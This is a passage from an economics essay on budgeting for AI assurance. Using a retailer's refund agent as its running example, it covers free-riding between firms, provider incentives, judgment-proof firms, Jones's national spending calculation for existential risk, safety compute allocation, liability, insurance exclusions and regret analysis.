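- **Best shot.** Reliability depends on whoever does most. Several retailers use the same model, the most thorough red team finds a trick that works on it, and the developer fixes the model for all of them.

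Varian assumes that each party weighs only its own benefits and costs. Suppose the retailer shares a system with a wholesaler whose expected loss is $500,000 a year, and spending is equally productive for both. Acting alone, the retailer would want $347,000 of protection and the wholesaler $124,000.

| Reliability depends on | What they spend if each decides alone | What would be best for the two together |
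|---|---|---|
| The sum of their efforts | Retailer $347,000, wholesaler nothing | $400,000 in total |
| The smaller effort | $124,000 each | $254,000 each |
| The larger effort | Retailer $347,000, wholesaler nothing | $400,000 by one of them |

When protection depends on the two firms' combined effort, or only on the greater effort, the wholesaler free-rides because the retailer already buys more protection than the wholesaler wants. When protection depends on the lesser effort, the retailer gains nothing by spending more than the wholesaler's $124,000. Both could spend even less, since neither gains by raising its spending alone, but Varian considers the outcome with the highest spending the likely one.

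The retailer can do most about its partner's low spending in the weakest-link case. If both raised their budgets to $254,000, the retailer would gain $199,000 a year and the wholesaler would lose $48,000. The retailer could pay the wholesaler $100,000 a year to do the extra work, and both would be better off. A company whose agent relies on a careless supplier may therefore gain more by paying for the supplier's tests than by adding to its own.

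The problem gets worse as more companies are involved. If ten retailers identical to this one all depend on the most thorough red team among them, that team still gets only $347,000, because one retailer's losses justify no more, although the best budget for the ten together is about $1.3 million. In a chain, each additional company adds to the chance that one of them finds care expensive and does little, so Varian concludes that larger systems are less reliable.

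The order of decisions also matters, and a model's developer decides before its customers do. When reliability depends on the parties' combined effort, the one that decides first can do nothing and leave the work to the other. Reliability is therefore never higher than if both decided at once, and may be lower.

### Model providers and their customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee, decides how much further training to pay for, and competes for customers. Accidents such as bad legal advice cost the agencies money through lost reputation or penalties. The provider loses nothing directly, but can charge more for a safer model.

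Expected accident costs fall with safety training according to the same formula as Gordon and Loeb's class I. Each agency has a target for total safety, k_m, and pays only for what the provider has not already supplied:

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Here k is the amount of safety data the agency collects, n is the amount the provider collects, and ρ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data carries over to the agency's own tasks. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and an agency's target is 300 examples. If the provider collects 10,000 examples, they are worth 100 of the agency's own, so the agency collects 200. If the provider collects 20,000, the agency collects only about 159, and the total is still 300. The provider's extra work saves its customers money but doesn't make their chatbots safer. This is Varian's total-effort case, in which more work by the provider makes the chatbots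 safer only if it does so much that the agencies stop collecting data altogether.

The provider may do too little because it recovers only part of that saving through its fees. With a flat subscription, equal bargaining power and ρ at 0.5, it collects a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit, as long as the agencies still do some work of their own. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. The agencies would pay jointly for a safer model, but each negotiates its fee alone, and part of what it pays for would help its rivals. Per-use fees make the shortfall larger than subscriptions do.

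Competition, however, pushes the agencies towards more safety. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals, so part of its gain comes at their expense. With five agencies whose services are moderately similar (γ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation) and accident costs that fall in proportion to the data (β = 1), each aims for a level of safety 53% above the one that would maximise their joint profit. That is still about 3% below the best level for agencies and travellers together, because travellers benefit from cheaper services. If the services are nearly identical (γ = 0.9), the agencies exceed the best level for both groups by about 14%.

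In Tsoy's model, competing deployers tend to spend more than is best for their industry, which is an objection to the idea that everyone spends too little on AI assurance. But this comparison counts the benefit to travellers without subtracting the direct harm they suffer from accidents. Tsoy adds that harm in an appendix and finds that it can move the best level of spending in either direction. The best level rises if training can remove most of the harm. It can fall if much of the harm would remain anyway, because selling less of the service then prevents more harm than further training does.

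Making the provider share the agencies' existing liability changes nothing in the model, because the provider raises its fees to match. A legal minimum for safety does raise total safety spending, though a strict minimum may lead some companies to give up the technology.

The results come from assumptions about costs and bargaining, with no data on what providers or their customers spend. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic harm and covers only modest errors that become rarer as training data grows. That includes the retailer's gradual losses from wrong refunds, but not the $50 million fault in the underlying model, which accounts for half of the retailer's average loss. The retailer could not have removed that fault by training on its own data, so it would have to rely on the provider, which has the weaker incentive.

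### Buying assurance of unknown quality

In Tsoy's model, companies know exactly how much safety each dollar buys, but in practice buyers of security often can't tell. Anderson argued that software security therefore works like Akerlof's market for used cars. Moore adds that nothing proves security was good as clearly as a breach proves it was bad.

Assurance has the same weakness. Suppose two firms offer to test the retailer's refund agent. One writes 300 independent cases. The other writes 30 and has a language model reword each of them ten ways, at perhaps a tenth of the cost. Both report "300 cases, no failures", although the second firm's cases are much weaker evidence. A buyer who reads only the summary will choose the cheaper firm, and the careful firm will have to lower its standards or leave the market.

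Hidden quality can also lead to a large budget. If the retailer unknowingly buys from firms that need $500,000 instead of $100,000 to halve its risk, its best budget rises to $500,000, and its spending plus remaining loss rises from $794,000 to $1.5 million. The retailer is then poorly protected despite a budget that looks generous. If the quality is low enough, the retailer should buy nothing, and a company that has bought bad assurance before may well conclude that no assurance is worth buying.

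Before signing a long contract, the retailer could plant 20 known faults in a copy of the agent and count how many each testing firm finds. This takes some staff time, and it works only if the planted faults resemble real ones.

Sellers of AI products may also spend too little on assurance, because their customers cannot see how safe an agent is. In Moore's account, a company trying to become the dominant platform gains most by releasing products quickly, and can leave security for later. Microsoft invested heavily in the security of Windows only after it had won the market, and the result, Windows Vista, arrived late and over budget.

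Some managers think customers notice better security. Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues (2025), in *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity*, surveyed 1,083 managers in Europe, the UK and the United States and found that managers increasingly saw security as a competitive advantage. Limited money, a shortage of skilled people and resistance within the company still held back spending, and small companies lagged behind large ones. The survey covers only managers' views, so it can't show whether customers pay more for better security.

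### How companies actually set budgets

Few companies seem to set a budget by comparing the last dollar spent with what it saves. *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (Moore, Dynes and Chang, 2015) reports that a few years earlier most firms had decided mainly by following industry best practice, without a detailed picture of their own risks. Many could not explain how cyber risk fitted in with the organisation's other risks, and security remained underfunded.

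The study is based on interviews with 40 executives, mostly heads of security at large organisations in finance, retail, healthcare and government. By 2015, according to HealthExec, more than 80% of them reported broad and growing support from senior managers and boards. IBM's security business sponsored the study, and Moore and colleagues accept that the findings do not generalise to the whole profession. The executives were also describing their own success in winning support, so they may have slightly overstated it.

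The firms in the study had largely moved from copying best practice to using frameworks, published lists of what a secure organisation should do. A framework helps a head of security explain the risks to the people who control the budget. But ENR, a construction magazine that covered the study, notes that the firms paid more attention to process than to outcomes, perhaps because they were busy closing gaps between the security they had and the security they wanted. A retailer that follows an AI framework this way might write a policy, hold one red-teaming exercise a year and document its model, all for $60,000, and then stop because it has done everything on the list, even though its own losses justify spending almost six times as much.

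Some budgets are low simply because there is nobody to do the work. My TechDecisions quotes Moore as saying that some senior managers want to fund security faster than their staff can grow, while others hold money back because they doubt the team could carry out the project. In the Gordon–Loeb model, spending produces protection immediately. But if the retailer has to wait a year to hire someone who can test agents, its best budget for this year is smaller, and raising it would mostly pay for tools that nobody uses.

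Boards rarely do the missing calculation themselves. *Inexpert Supervision*, an interview study of how company boards oversee cyber security, found that directors without expertise often ask superficial questions ("How are we doing?") or react to the news ("Could that happen to us?"). Some rely on the head of security, whom they supervise, to teach them how to do so. Such a board is easiest to persuade to spend on assurance just after a failure has made headlines.

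Waiting for a failure before spending on assurance is expensive. If the retailer spends nothing until its first serious failure, that failure will come after five years on average and cost $10 million. Over the same five years, the best budget and the remaining losses would have cost about $4 million in total. Spending after an incident may also achieve less, as Kwon and Johnson found when they compared early and reactive spending at hospitals.

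A failure should still change the budget somewhat, because it is evidence about the risk. Suppose the retailer thinks its yearly failure probability without spending is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. After a failure, 30% is three times as likely as 10%, so the average rises from 20% to 25% and the best budget rises from $347,000 to $400,000. If the board doubles the budget instead, either the old budget was too low or the new one is too high.

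The interviews suggest that budgets follow incidents, but how often they do is unclear. In the 2026 IANS survey, only 3% of security chiefs with growing budgets gave a major breach in their industry as a reason. That question was about other companies' breaches, though, and a failure of an organisation's own agent would probably affect its budget more.

### The argument that modest spending is rational

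There is a reasonable case that companies don't underspend, judged by their own interests. Romanosky (2016) examined more than 12,000 cyber incidents in the Advisen data and found that a typical one cost the company less than $200,000, about 0.4% of its yearly revenue and close to what it spent on IT security in a year. Schneier (2016), in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, concludes that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches.

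Romanosky told Insurance Journal (2016) that, compared with everything else companies face, "the cyber risks often aren't as big a deal as we think". In his account, companies minimise their costs just as people do and should not be blamed for it. The article contrasts his cost estimate with the Ponemon Institute's figure of $3.5 million for a data breach, from a 2014 survey of 314 companies.

This is a strong argument against the claim that companies are simply careless. If a typical incident costs a company $200,000 and happens once every five years, the expected loss is $40,000 a year, so a company that already spends $200,000 on security has little reason to spend more. But Romanosky counted only the costs to the companies that had the incidents. Spending little can be in a company's own interest even when outsiders lose several times as much as it does, as in the retailer's example.

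The typical cost is also the wrong basis for a budget, because a small share of claims accounts for about half of the money. Insurance Journal reports that NetDiligence collected 10,464 insurance claims from incidents between 2019 and 2023. About 2% came from companies with revenue of $2 billion or more, and these made up $2.0 billion of the $3.9 billion total. That works out at roughly $10 million per claim for the large companies and $185,000 for the others. Romanosky's figure therefore still describes most claims well, but it is almost no guide to the largest ones. Company size explains part of this gap, so a small firm should not assume that it faces the large companies' average. But claims in the next year's collection, which Carrier Management (2025) describes, ranged from less than $1,000 to more than $500 million, and a $500 million claim equals 2,500 typical ones.

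Typical losses may have grown as well. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body funded by insurers, puts the median loss at $190,000 fifteen years ago and nearly $3 million now, a rise of about 20% a year. The costliest tenth of incidents now average more than $28 million. The size of the rise is doubtful, because insurers gain when companies worry about large losses and Cyentia's estimate of a typical loss between 2015 and 2024 is much lower, at $603,000. Both estimates indicate that Romanosky's figure is out of date.

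If every failure cost the retailer only 0.4% of its revenue, as the slow leak does, its best budget would be $100,000. When the larger scenarios are included, that budget leaves the retailer about $306,000 a year worse off than the best budget would. A small budget makes sense for a company whose agent can do little damage, such as an agent that issues small vouchers, but a company whose agent can rewrite customers' orders has to budget for failures it has probably never seen.

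## When the loss could exceed what the organisation can pay

The $50 million fault in the underlying model would hurt the retailer badly, but the retailer could probably pay for it. A smaller company with the same agent might not be able to, and some AI systems could cause losses greater than the value of almost any company. Outsiders who win in court can then go unpaid because the company has run out of money.

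### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a person or firm "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders it to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that the prospect of liability then gives too little reason to take care. Somebody with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, and so treats the accident exactly like a $30,000 one. In Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, each party chooses the level of care that minimises

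x + p(x) × min(y, h)

Here x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of harm, h is the size of the harm and y is the party's assets. This is the Gordon–Loeb calculation with the loss capped at y.

Suppose a firm with $50 million of assets runs an AI system that has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. As in the retailer's example, the first $100,000 of spending halves the probability. For society, αvL is 100 and the best budget is (√100 − 1) × $100,000 = $900,000 a year. The firm can lose only its $50 million, so its αvL is 5 and its best budget is about $124,000 a year. At that budget, another dollar of spending would prevent $20 of expected harm but save the firm only $1.

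| Firm's assets | Best spending for the firm | Failure probability | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0 | 1% | $10 million |
| $50 million | $124,000 | 0.45% | $4.5 million |
| $250 million | $400,000 | 0.2% | $2 million |
| $1 billion | $900,000 | 0.1% | $1 million |

The firm has even less reason to make the harm smaller. If limiting the system's authority halved the damage to $500 million, expected harm would fall by $2.2 million a year at the firm's own budget, but the firm would gain nothing because a failure would still cost it everything it has.

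The organisation also has too much reason to run the system at all. Its spending and the expected loss of its assets together cost it about $350,000 a year, so it will run a system that earns $1 million a year. Even with the best possible budget, that system costs society $1.9 million a year in spending and expected harm.

The problem can also arise with harms of less than a billion dollars. If a company with $5 million of assets ran the retailer's agent, the average loss it counted would fall from $10 million to $3.5 million, and its best assurance budget would fall from $347,000 to about $165,000.

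Two things weaken this result a little. First, money the firm spends on care can't be taken from it after a failure, so care effectively costs slightly less than its price, though Shavell notes that this matters little when harm is unlikely. Second, bankruptcy may cost the owners more than today's assets. If the $50 million firm would also lose future profits worth $30 million, its best budget rises to $183,000, still far below $900,000.

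Evidence suggests that firms spend less on preventing harm when their liability is limited. *The Limits of Limited Liability* studied a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies stronger protection from their subsidiaries' liabilities. Toxic emissions from the subsidiaries rose by 5–9%, apparently because they invested less in reducing pollution and not because they produced more. A large company could similarly limit its liability by putting a risky AI agent into a subsidiary with few assets.

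### What a country should spend: Jones's calculation

No company has enough assets to pay for the worst outcomes. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, but US government agencies routinely value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so $131 billion would cover about 13,000 deaths. For an AI system that could kill millions, a calculation based on the company's own losses is almost useless for setting the budget, and it is better to ask what a whole country should spend.

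In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000. This is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). Because it is a one-off amount for the rest of a life, Jones spreads it over the period of danger. If the risk arises once, at some point in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5–10% of income a year could be reasonable.

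Covid-19 provides a rough check. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by reducing economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones thinks the AI risk is plausibly at least as large, but accepts that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

A person might pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk, but not for a programme that barely reduces it. Jones therefore adds the effectiveness of spending:

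s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a remaining life, measured in years of average consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000, or about 180). The last term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1%, the right side is 1.8%, so the country should spend a little under 1.8% of GDP a year.

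The full model lets effectiveness fall as spending rises. If the country spends a share s of GDP every year for T years, the risk that remains is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)]

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the part of it that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that part which a whole year's GDP would remove. Jones's starting values are 1% for δ₀, a half for both φ and ξ, and ten years for T. The best spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

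| Change to the starting values | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts, as large as today's population | 29.5% |

Only the figures in the last row include any value for people not yet born. To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, such as a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, but the best level was still zero in 13% of the runs.

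The best spending is zero when, approximately,

ξ × T × W < 1

W is what people would pay, as a multiple of a year's GDP, to remove all the removable risk. With the starting values, W is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the same spending removed a fifth as much risk, the left side would be 0.6 and the country should spend nothing. The retailer's formula has the same kind of cut-off, where αvL equals 1.

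### How much rests on the risk and on what money can do

Jones's two versions of the short calculation show how uncertain the inputs are. The March 2025 paper uses a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01. The July 2025 slides use a risk of 0.1% and an η of 0.1, and also arrive at 1.8% of GDP because the two tenfold changes cancel out. Under the same calculation, the country should spend about 0.18% of GDP, or $56 billion a year, with the lower value of both inputs, and about 15%, or $4.7 trillion, with the higher value of both.

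The evidence on the size of the risk is opinion. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Jones's starting value of 1% looks cautious by comparison, but people who are good at building AI systems are not necessarily good at forecasting an event that has never happened. With Jones's other values, the best spending is 16% of GDP if the risk is 1%, but zero if the risk is below about 0.24%.

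There is even less evidence on what the money would achieve. The retailer can send half of its refund requests through a new check and count the errors, but nobody can run a trial like that for extinction. Jones ended the July slides by asking what evidence there is that such spending works. The money would also be hard to spend well at first. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, which would pay for about 310,000 researchers at $1 million each, including computing.

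The 65% figure is the share of Jones's assumed combinations for which the model gives spending of 1% of GDP, not the probability that spending this much is right. If half of the runs had used risks below 0.1%, far more than a third would have given zero spending.

A result of zero also doesn't rule out slowing down or stopping, which a country could still do if money can't reduce the risk. Jones assumes that somebody will develop the technology and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) includes the choice not to develop it. In its model, a planner acting for everybody would pay a lot to avoid extinction, and might prefer not to develop AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work if the risk could not be cut to zero. That preference reverses if there is no limit to how much better off extra consumption can make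 people, because a vast gain can then outweigh a small chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a lot to reduce the risk.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. Jones agrees, telling Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". This broad claim is more believable than any particular percentage, since even the lowest combination above gives $56 billion a year. But it holds only if money can reduce the risk at all.

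Jones doesn't expect AI companies to spend these sums by choice, because each one reasons that the others will race whatever it does, so it might as well race too. One of Jones's ideas is a tax on AI chips, which would fund safety research even if the companies wouldn't choose to. The tax would not by itself make a company test its own systems more thoroughly.

### Computing power for safety research

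Researchers and companies have previously proposed setting aside a fixed share of resources for safety. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to align superintelligent AI. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) contrasts both proposals with the very different position two years later. Anthropic estimates, based on rough labels, that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to monitor their models, with outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord does not specify how much computing should go to safety. The 6%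 covers only computing, while the call for a third covered whole budgets and a wider range of work, but this difference in scope can't explain much of such a large gap.

Gan's paper is about who should give up computing power if safety gets more of it. In the starting case, a laboratory uses 50% of its chips for research that makes models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% for paying customers. The laboratory takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts, and there is a 75% chance that people lose control of AI on the way.

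A regulator then allows customers to lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have received in those 18 months. If the extra computing for safety research comes out of customers' services, its share of all computing can rise from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The same loss of services reduces the risk further if most of it comes early, because safety knowledge gained at the start makes everything that follows safer. The best plan of this kind starts with more than a third of all computing in safety research, returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability, and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51%.

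Taking chips from customers reduces the services they get now but delays nothing. Taking chips from capability research delays better models and the day when that research ends and frees its chips. If customers could use those chips at once, the delay does a lot of harm, so the chips for extra safety work should come from customers. If they could not, some should come from capability research too. In Gan's starting case, the break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% of computing after the research ends.

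The answer also depends on the share of its computing that a laboratory already spends on research. If that share is above 64%, slowing research is the better choice however much computing customers could use later, because taking a small part of a large research allocation causes little delay. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from these figures that the extra safety computing should come from capability research. However, the 73% includes free users and Anthropic's own use of its models, so the true research share could be below 64%.

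Like Jones, Gan has to assume how well safety research works. The 75% risk at full speed and the judgement that a safer regime would cut it to 40% both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan derives the value of safety work from that judgement, treating the safer regime as a 12-month pause at the start. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the best customer-funded plan cuts it to 14%, and the answer about who should pay stays the same. Gan also takes the 11.5% limit as given. The paper is therefore a better guide to who should pay, and when, than to how much safety is worth.

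### Liability and fines

Governments can use liability and fines to try to make companies bear the losses they cause. Both add to L. If the retailer expects a $2 million fine after any serious failure, its average loss rises from $10 million to $12 million and its best budget from $347,000 to $390,000.

Larger penalties stop giving a firm a reason to spend more on assurance once its potential liability exceeds its assets. A firm with $50 million that faces $1 billion of claims can lose only the $50 million, so adding a $2 billion fine would not change its assurance budget.

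The type of liability has some effect on how much a firm spends. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court considers proper, so a firm that spends the full $900,000 escapes liability. Shavell showed that a negligence rule therefore gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care. In the example, a firm with slightly more than $250 million would spend the full $900,000 under a negligence rule but only about $400,000 under strict liability. The $50 million firm would still choose to be negligent, because that would cost it only about $350,000 a year. A negligence rule also relies on courts to know what proper care is, which is hard when nobody has measured how well AI assurance works.

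Fines can work even on the $50 million firm if they punish inadequate testing rather than the harm itself. Spending $124,000 instead of $900,000 leaves the firm about $600,000 a year better off. If an inspector visits one year in five, a fine of slightly more than $3 million cancels that gain, and the firm can afford it.

### Insurance that prices the risk or excludes it

Insurance could also make a firm consider harm it cannot pay for, but the firm has little reason to buy it. If the $50 million firm spent $900,000 on assurance, full insurance would cost at least $1 million a year, and 95% of that would pay for harm its victims would otherwise bear.

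A government can make insurance compulsory. Shavell found that the effect then depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the firm is. If it can, the premium falls as the firm takes more care, and the firm behaves as if the insured loss were its own. If it can't, the firm pays the same premium whatever it does and has less reason to be careful than before. For the $50 million firm:

| Arrangement | Loss that the firm's spending can save it | Firm's best spending |
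|---|---|---|
| Liability without insurance | $50 million | $124,000 |
| Compulsory cover of $250 million, premium depends on care | $300 million | $448,000 |
| Compulsory full cover, premium depends on care | $1 billion | $900,000 |
| Compulsory full cover, same premium for everyone | $0 | $0 |

From 2001, Texas required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, and insurers set premiums partly by each driller's safety record. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers then broke water-protection rules noticeably less often, while the record of large drillers hardly changed. Some of the improvement came from small drillers cutting production and the worst offenders leaving the market. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), the study behind these findings, reports that most of the lost production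 moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Because the large drillers serve as a comparison group, this is better evidence than most of the security surveys offer. Unlike the drillers' insurers, though, an insurer of AI agents has very few years of violations to look at.

In 2026 insurers have mostly moved towards excluding AI losses. Older policies didn't mention AI, so they often covered it by default, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons considers the insurers' concern reasonable, because one badly adjusted AI system on a production line can lead to thousands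 of identical claims instead of one.

It is not yet clear how many policies will contain these exclusions. A lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) had seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them, but how widely insurers use them will become clear only as companies renew their policies. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies. Many other policies still don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that this could lead to disputed claims.

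For the retailer, exclusions in professional policies matter more than those in general liability policies, because its agent mostly causes financial losses rather than injuries. Suppose a professional policy used to pay claims from the retailer's customers, which are $2 million in the trick scenario and $13 million in the model fault. These claims make up $2.1 million of the average loss. With this cover, the retailer's best assurance budget is about $297,000. If an exclusion removes the cover, the best budget returns to $347,000. If the policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes AI, and the retailer thinks it has an even chance of being paid, the best budget is about $323,000. An exclusion gives the retailer a reason to spend more on assurance, but that reason is much weaker for a judgment-proof firm, which leaves most of the loss to its victims.

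New cover is appearing too. Some British insurers are writing AI explicitly into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, while US insurers concentrate on exclusions. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that plans to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor would be able to see how carefully a customer runs its agents, as Shavell's model requires. But it has just raised $10 million, and the retailer's worst scenario costs $50 million. Unless a larger insurer backs it, Harbor might also be unable to pay.

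Most companies have not bought AI-specific policies, according to Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so it gains if they start to price that risk. Still, a retailer can ask its broker what its own policies cover, and it should do so before it settles on a value for L.

### Required testing as a floor

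A government can also set the spending directly. If the law requires a minimum amount of testing, a firm spends the larger of that minimum and the budget that is best for it. A minimum of $900,000 would make the $50 million firm spend $776,000 more. Its own expected loss would fall by about $174,000, so the net cost of compliance would be about $600,000 a year. Counting the whole $900,000 as the cost of compliance would overstate it by half. Society would be $2.7 million a year better off.

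The same minimum is wasteful where the risk is small, as an industry norm was for the company with the voucher agent. The EU's AI Act tries to avoid this waste by reserving its heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit decisions. A refund agent probably does not count as high-risk. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). If the $50 million firm's system were subject to those duties, each year of delay would save the firm about $600,000 and leave society $2.7 million worse off.

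A legal minimum also works only if regulators enforce it. *Too Liable To Regulate* (2026) examined US coal mines and onshore gas wells whose owners owe large sums for cleaning up. Regulators often decline to enforce the rules against them, apparently because taxpayers would be left with the clean-up if the firm went into liquidation. An AI regulator could face the same problem with a small company whose failing agent runs part of a hospital or a payment system. The regulator would find it easier to insist on testing before the company deploys the agent, when stopping the launch would do the public little harm.

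## Settling on a budget when the inputs are uncertain

The retailer's budget of $347,000 depends on a failure probability, a loss and a productivity of spending. All three are guesses, and the retailer cannot measure them before its next budget meeting. It can still reach a defensible figure by using ranges instead of single numbers and asking which wrong guesses would cost it most.

### From failure scenarios to a range of budgets

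The earlier steps combine into one procedure:

1. List the ways in which the system could fail seriously.
2. Give each one a low, a likely and a high figure for its yearly probability and its cost.
3. Do the same for α, the productivity of spending.
4. Calculate the best budget for every combination of these figures.
5. Add harm to outsiders, and check the result against any legal minimum.
6. Choose a figure by a rule agreed beforehand.
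7. Write down the date and the events that will reopen the decision.

For the retailer, the first two steps might look like this, with the low, likely and high figures in that order:

| Scenario | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow leak | 5%, 10%, 40% | $1m, $2m, $5m | $0.05m, $0.2m, $2m |
| Trick that spreads | 2%, 8%, 20% | $2.5m, $10m, $30m | $0.05m, $0.8m, $6m |
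| Fault in the underlying model | 0.5%, 2%, 12% | $20m, $50m, $100m | $0.1m, $1m, $12m |
| Total | | | $0.2m, $2m, $20m |

The three scenarios are unlikely to all be at their high ends together, but they could be, because a single cause, such as an agent with more authority than anyone realised, would push them all up.

For α, suppose the range runs from 0.1 to 10 per $100,000. The first $100,000 then removes 9% of the risk at the low end and 91% at the high end. This is wide, but narrower than the 0.02 to 13 implied by the interval around the Israeli study's estimate. The best budgets are:

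| α per $100,000 | Expected loss $0.2m | Expected loss $2m | Expected loss $20m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0 | $414,000 | $3.47m |
| 1 | $41,000 | $347,000 | $1.31m |
| 10 | $35,000 | $131,000 | $437,000 |

Harm to outsiders moves the retailer to the right in this table. If each failure does $20 million of such harm, the budget in the likely case is $675,000. A legal minimum replaces any lower figure, and it can be large compared with a deployer's budget. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced models, loosely estimates that the simplest audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the most thorough several million dollars a year. If a regulator held the retailer to a rule designed for those companies, one audit could use up its whole budget.

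### What a wrong estimate costs

A range from nothing to $3.47 million doesn't help a finance director much. It is more useful to know how much a particular budget would lose if the guesses behind it were wrong. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, define regret as the extra cost of a decision compared with the best decision for the scenario that actually occurs. Suppose the retailer fixes its budget at $347,000 and one of its guesses is wrong by a factor of ten:

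| What is true | Best budget | Yearly cost with the best budget | Yearly cost with $347,000 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss is $20m, not $2m | $1.31m | $2.73m | $4.82m | $2.09m |
| Expected loss is $0.2m, not $2m | $41,000 | $183,000 | $392,000 | $209,000 |
| α is ten times higher | $131,000 | $273,000 | $403,000 | $130,000 |
| α is ten times lower | $414,000 | $1.83m | $1.83m | $3,000 |

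The cost in each case is the spending plus the expected loss that remains. For class I with β = 1, the regret of a budget z, when the best budget z* is above zero, simplifies to

α(z − z*)²/(αz + 1).

Because the formula squares the gap between the two budgets, large gaps are disproportionately expensive. If the true expected loss is $20 million, the retailer spends $967,000 too little. If it is $0.2 million, the retailer spends $306,000 too much, and the regret is a tenth as large. Overspending can waste at most the budget, but the cost of underspending grows with the loss.

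Errors in α, the effectiveness of spending, matter less here. If protection works ten times better than expected, the retailer has overpaid but is very safe. If it works ten times worse, the best budget hardly changes, because the expected and actual values of α both lie near the level at which the best budget peaks. Mazzoccoli and Naldi's *Robustness of Optimal Investment Decisions in Mixed Insurance/Investment Cyber Risk Management* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that combines security spending and insurance. A firm needs an accurate estimate of its vulnerability but can tolerate larger errors in its estimate of how effective its spending is.

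So in this example the mistake to avoid is underestimating the loss. That depends on several assumptions:

- **The ranges are equally wide.** If the retailer knew its expected loss to within a factor of two, underestimating it would cost at most $77,000 a year, which is less than the $130,000 from underestimating α.
- **Only one guess is wrong.** If the expected loss is $20 million and α is also ten times lower, the regret is $7.25 million.
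- **Returns diminish slowly.** Under the class II formula, where every $100,000 halves the probability again, a loss ten times too low costs $966,000 a year and one ten times too high costs $202,000. The underestimate is still worse, but by a factor of about five instead of ten.
- **The retailer pays its own losses and keeps the budget for the whole year.** A judgment-proof firm would feel less of the $20 million, and a firm that corrected its mistake after six months would pay about half the regret.

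### Three rules for choosing

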